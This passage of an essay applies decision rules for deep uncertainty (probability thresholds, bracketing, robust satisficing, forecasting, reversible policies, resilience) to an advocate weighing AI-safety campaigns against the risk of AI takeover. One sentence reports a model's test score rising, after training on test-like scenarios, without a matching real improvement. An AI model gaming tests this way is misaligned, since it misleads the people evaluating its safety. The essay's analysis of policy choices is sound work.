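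In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni asks people to be clear about which of these reasons they are acting on. He thinks someone who campaigns because nobody has offered anything better should admit it, and will then be more willing to change course when a better option appears. Such an advocate would also mislead donors by telling them that the campaign probably lowers the risk of takeover.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

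Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The aim is to avoid what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any ordinary good. *Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses this proposal and others, such as capping how valuable an outcome can be.

The result depends on the threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. At that threshold the advocate ignores every figure in the table and gives the money to charity. If the threshold is one in a trillion, the advocate ignores none of them and the rule makes no difference.

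A threshold in between is worse than either. At 100 billionths, the advocate would count the test's best-guess *p* of 150 but ignore its *c* of 70. The test would then seem to save 1,200 lives instead of 640, only because its harm is less likely than its benefit.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses a chain of trades to argue that tiny probabilities should count. Suppose that halving the chance of success is always worthwhile if success would save three times as many lives. Someone who could save one life for certain should then prefer a 50% chance of saving three, and should prefer a 25% chance of saving nine even more. After 20 such steps, they should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving about 3.5 billion people. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements leaves things better than they were at the start.

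Thresholds also cause problems when many people act. If 100,000 advocates each have an independent one-in-10-million chance of preventing a takeover, together they have a chance of about 1%, yet each would ignore their own chance. Kollin and colleagues note that versions of the rule can lead people to rank options in a circle, or to choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens.

Fanaticism is still uncomfortable, but the advocate's case is a mild example of it, because the people at stake are alive today and voters already take chances of one in 10 million seriously. The stronger reason to doubt the figures in the table is that they are poorly founded, and a threshold doesn't separate well-founded small probabilities from invented ones.

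### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called bracketing. They illustrate it with a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets do 10 units of good now and the wishes do 1. But saving lives might also deplete resources, and the donor can only narrow the chance of depletion to between 30% and 80% with the nets, compared with 30% with the wishes. Once the donor includes future generations, the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15 units and the wishes are worth 6. Under maximality, either gift is permissible.

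Most people would choose the nets anyway, and bracketing supports that choice. The donor can't tell which gift is better for future generations, so bracketing sets them aside and compares the gifts by their effects on everyone else.

The donor has to be careful about what to set aside. Suppose option A gives Carol 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ann or Bob, depending on a fact nobody knows. Option B gives 20 units to whichever of Ann and Bob would get nothing under A. B is better in total whatever the fact is, by 20 units to 11, but nobody can say which option is better for Ann or which is better for Bob. A donor who considered each person separately would set aside Ann and Bob, be left with only Carol, and choose A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups of people for which the overall comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, and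 B is better for them in total.

The advocate can divide the consequences by time. Suppose that no takeover can happen in the next two years and that the options have these effects:

| Option | Lives saved within two years | Lives saved later, through takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential test | 4 | −800 to +2,240 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | +40 to +440 |
| Donation | 16 | 0 |

Incident reporting beats the donation because it saves more lives in total under every probability. The donation beats the test because the test's later effects are unclear and the donation saves more lives within two years. By the same reasoning, the test beats incident reporting by four lives to one, so each option loses to one of the others.

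This is the main objection to bracketing. Someone with such preferences could swap incident reporting for the test, swap the test for the donation, and then pay to swap the donation for incident reporting, ending up where they started with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply by extending bracketing to series of choices, where it avoids such losses by taking the whole series into account. For a single choice, they suggest dropping an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. An advocate following this rule would keep all three options in the table, but would drop the benchmark if it saves nobody within two years.

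Bracketing usually favours near-term causes, because people know more about near-term effects. Its verdict also depends on how one divides up the consequences. DiGiovanni points out that some moments in future people's lives would exist only if a donation backfired. The donor can be sure that the donation harms those people at those moments, and equally sure that it benefits others, so considering each group separately leads to conflicting verdicts. He also doubts how much weight the verdicts deserve, because a reason to save a life feels weaker to him than an ordinary one if it holds only after setting other effects aside.

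An advocate can apply the same idea to moral theories. One who thinks DiGiovanni is probably right, but gives some weight to following a best guess, could set aside DiGiovanni's view, which offers no verdict, and act on the best guess. This is harder when the remaining views conflict, as they do here, where the best guess favours the test and the harm-averse rule favours incident reporting.

### Good enough under most probabilities

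Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule associated with planning methods from the research organisation RAND. An advocate following this rule decides what result would be good enough, rather than looking for the best option, and picks the option that reaches that result under the largest share of the probabilities.

Suppose the advocate considers an option good enough if it matches the donation, and gives equal weight to every combination of *p* and *c* in the table. Incident reporting is good enough under all of the combinations, the test under 84% of them and the benchmark under 31%, so the advocate campaigns for incident reporting. But if an option must save 480 lives to be good enough, incident reporting never qualifies, while the test qualifies under 62% of the combinations. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the planning literature on how to set this level.

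Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for good enough instead of choosing the option that is best under the most combinations of probabilities. That rule favors the test, which does more good than incident reporting under about 74% of combinations. But suppose the advocate drafts three almost identical versions of the test, each slightly better than the others under a third of those combinations. Each version is then best under about 25%, so the rule favors incident reporting, which is still best under 26%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from each other.

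A deeper objection is that "the largest share of the probabilities" seems to require a probability for each probability, which the advocate lacked. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if there is no single correct probability, we can measure the share of the set that supports an option without saying how likely each member is to be correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and giving the members equal weight still affects the answer.

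The planning methods may be more useful than the final rule. In one climate study, researchers simulated carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of both under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then searched for conditions in which their preferred policy would fail. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how a first round of simulations for flood defences could suggest new wall layouts to try. The advocate could similarly use the comparison to improve the proposals, which may do more good than just choosing between them.

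### Forecasting nearer outcomes

The advocate can also judge a campaign by outcomes that forecasters can predict and score within a few years. Each proposal has at least one such outcome, though each leaves an important question unanswered.

| Campaign | Nearer outcome | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Three large developers publish scores within a year | That publishing them made anyone more careful |
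| Confidential test | The rule delays a release within two years | That the delayed model was dangerous, or that no careless rival gained from the delay |
| Incident reporting | A developer fixes a fault that another reported | That such faults could have contributed to a takeover |

Forecasters have a track record on questions of this kind, and the advocate can learn from mistakes. If forecasters give a campaign almost no chance of changing the law or a company's policy, the advocate can drop it without estimating its effect on the risk of AI takeover.

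To see what remains uncertain, let *m* be the amount by which a campaign raises the chance of the nearer outcome, and *g* the average fall in takeover risk when the campaign brings that outcome about. Then:

- fall in takeover risk = *m* × *g* + effects that bypass the nearer outcome

Suppose the test campaign raises the chance of a delayed release by *m*, which is between one and three percentage points, and *g* is between −5 and +10 in a million. Ignoring other effects, the campaign could raise the risk by up to 150 billionths or lower it by up to 300 billionths. If forecasters then establish that *m* is exactly two points, those limits shrink to 100 and 200 billionths. The advocate has a better estimate of how large the effect could be, but still can't tell whether the campaign raises or lowers the risk.

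When Anthropic trained on scenarios that resembled a test, the test score improved without a matching improvement elsewhere. An advocate who counts laws passed may similarly start to prefer laws that pass easily. One defence is to choose outcomes later in the causal chain. A delayed release is better evidence than a new law, and a dangerous fault that the developer fixed during the delay is better still.

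Some research could help with *g* indirectly. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered important new considerations. If a method stayed accurate even in fields where such discoveries were frequent, that would be some reason to trust it on AI.

### Removing a known route to harm

Comparing two versions of a proposal is often easier than judging whether either does good overall. Suppose 30 of the 50 billionths in the benchmark's best-guess *c* come from developers training on its tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would remove that harm but make the results harder for outsiders to check, which might reduce *p* from 40 to 30 billionths. The change would improve the expected effect by 20 billionths, from −10 to +10.

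The advocate could be right about the change even if they are wrong about the rest of *c*, because most of the unknown effects are the same in both versions. The advocate only has to compare the harm removed with the benefit lost. A redesign can create new dangers, as NASA found when it stopped using Freon, but a small change usually creates fewer than a whole new policy does.

The confidential test could include a rule that passing never entitles a developer to weaken its other safeguards. This would reduce false reassurance while barely weakening the test's ability to stop a dangerous release. For incident reporting, developers could send technical details to the regulator first and publish them once others have fixed the same fault, so that attackers learn less. Neither change does much about the risk that stopping a release lets a careless rival take the lead. Removing that risk requires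 a rule that also covers the rival.

### Keeping options open

An advocate who expects to know more later can choose policies that are easy to reverse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test lowers the risk by 200 billionths and a 40% chance that it raises it by 100 billionths, which gives the best guess of +80. If the law expires after two years unless legislators renew it, and they always let a harmful law lapse after it has done a quarter of its harm, the expected effect rises to +110. If they also let a helpful law lapse a fifth of the time, after a quarter of its benefit, the expected effect is still +92.

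These gains depend on legislators being able to tell which rule is harmful, which is also hard for the advocate. Legislators must also be able to act in time, and nobody could repeal the rule if a takeover happened in the first two years.

A broader version of this policy is to build capacity, by saving money, training people or doing research, so that better-informed people can act later. One competition entrant argued that unawareness is a reason to do this, because much of the value of capacity lies in responding to considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni objects that people understand the full consequences of building capacity as poorly as those of any other strategy. Its side effects on events such as a takeover might be large enough to outweigh the benefit of being better prepared. For instance, an advocate who saves the $80,000 might lead other donors to save too, and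 an urgent project that would have prevented a disaster might then go unfunded. Training more people in AI safety might also draw attention to AI and speed up its development.

He is right that building capacity can have unforeseen effects too. But the side effects of quietly saving money for two years seem small compared with those of changing how every developer releases its models. If the advocate expects good evidence about *q* within that time, for example from the first results of a similar law elsewhere, waiting is reasonable. If the decisive releases are likely to come sooner, the money may arrive too late to affect them.

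### Protection that doesn't depend on the forecast

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad mix of defences, and making AI systems behave as intended is only one of them. They consider resilience the most neglected today. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree so much about what is coming.

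The advocate might, for example, work on making software more secure or on screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures protect people from human attackers as well as from AI, so they are useful even if a takeover was never going to happen. They also make it less important to agree on the background risk, because people who disagree as much as the two groups in the 2023 exercise could still support the same measure if it were cheap enough.

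Resilience only partly addresses the risk of takeover, because it can help society withstand an attempt but not recover from an irreversible takeover. More secure computers would make it harder for a model to spread, but a developer who thinks society is well protected might also take more risks. The advocate still has to judge whether this would undo the benefit, although the benefits unrelated to takeover would remain either way.

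*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments should invest in resilience, because otherwise they will end up resorting to more onerous and less effective restrictions on AI. It argues that resilience is neglected partly because rules for AI companies are much easier to justify than rules for society at large. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they warn against making the status quo a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. The stopping rule has the same drawback whenever it delays a useful model that was safe.

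"Resilience" can also be too vague to campaign for. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on more than 50 experts, who did not fully agree on a definition. Some meant recovering data after an AI agent deletes it, and others meant not depending on a single model. The OpenAI Foundation has also committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to the article. If that money goes to the protection the advocate has in mind, the advocate's campaigning will add less.

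### Doing nothing is also a choice

Not knowing whether campaigning for the test would raise or lower the risk is as much a reason against not campaigning as against campaigning. Compared with campaigning, not campaigning could leave the risk anywhere from 280 billionths higher to 100 billionths lower. Some of DiGiovanni's critics conclude that no two actions are ever incomparable, since people always have to choose one of them.

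DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for either option. His argument doesn't recommend doing nothing, so someone who uses it to defend doing nothing needs a further reason. One ordinary reason is that the campaign takes a year and costs $80,000, and asking donors to pay for it requires a justification that staying at home doesn't. Someone averse to causing harm also has a reason to hold back when *p* and *c* are close. But an advocate may also have an ordinary reason to run the campaign, such as a promise to colleagues.
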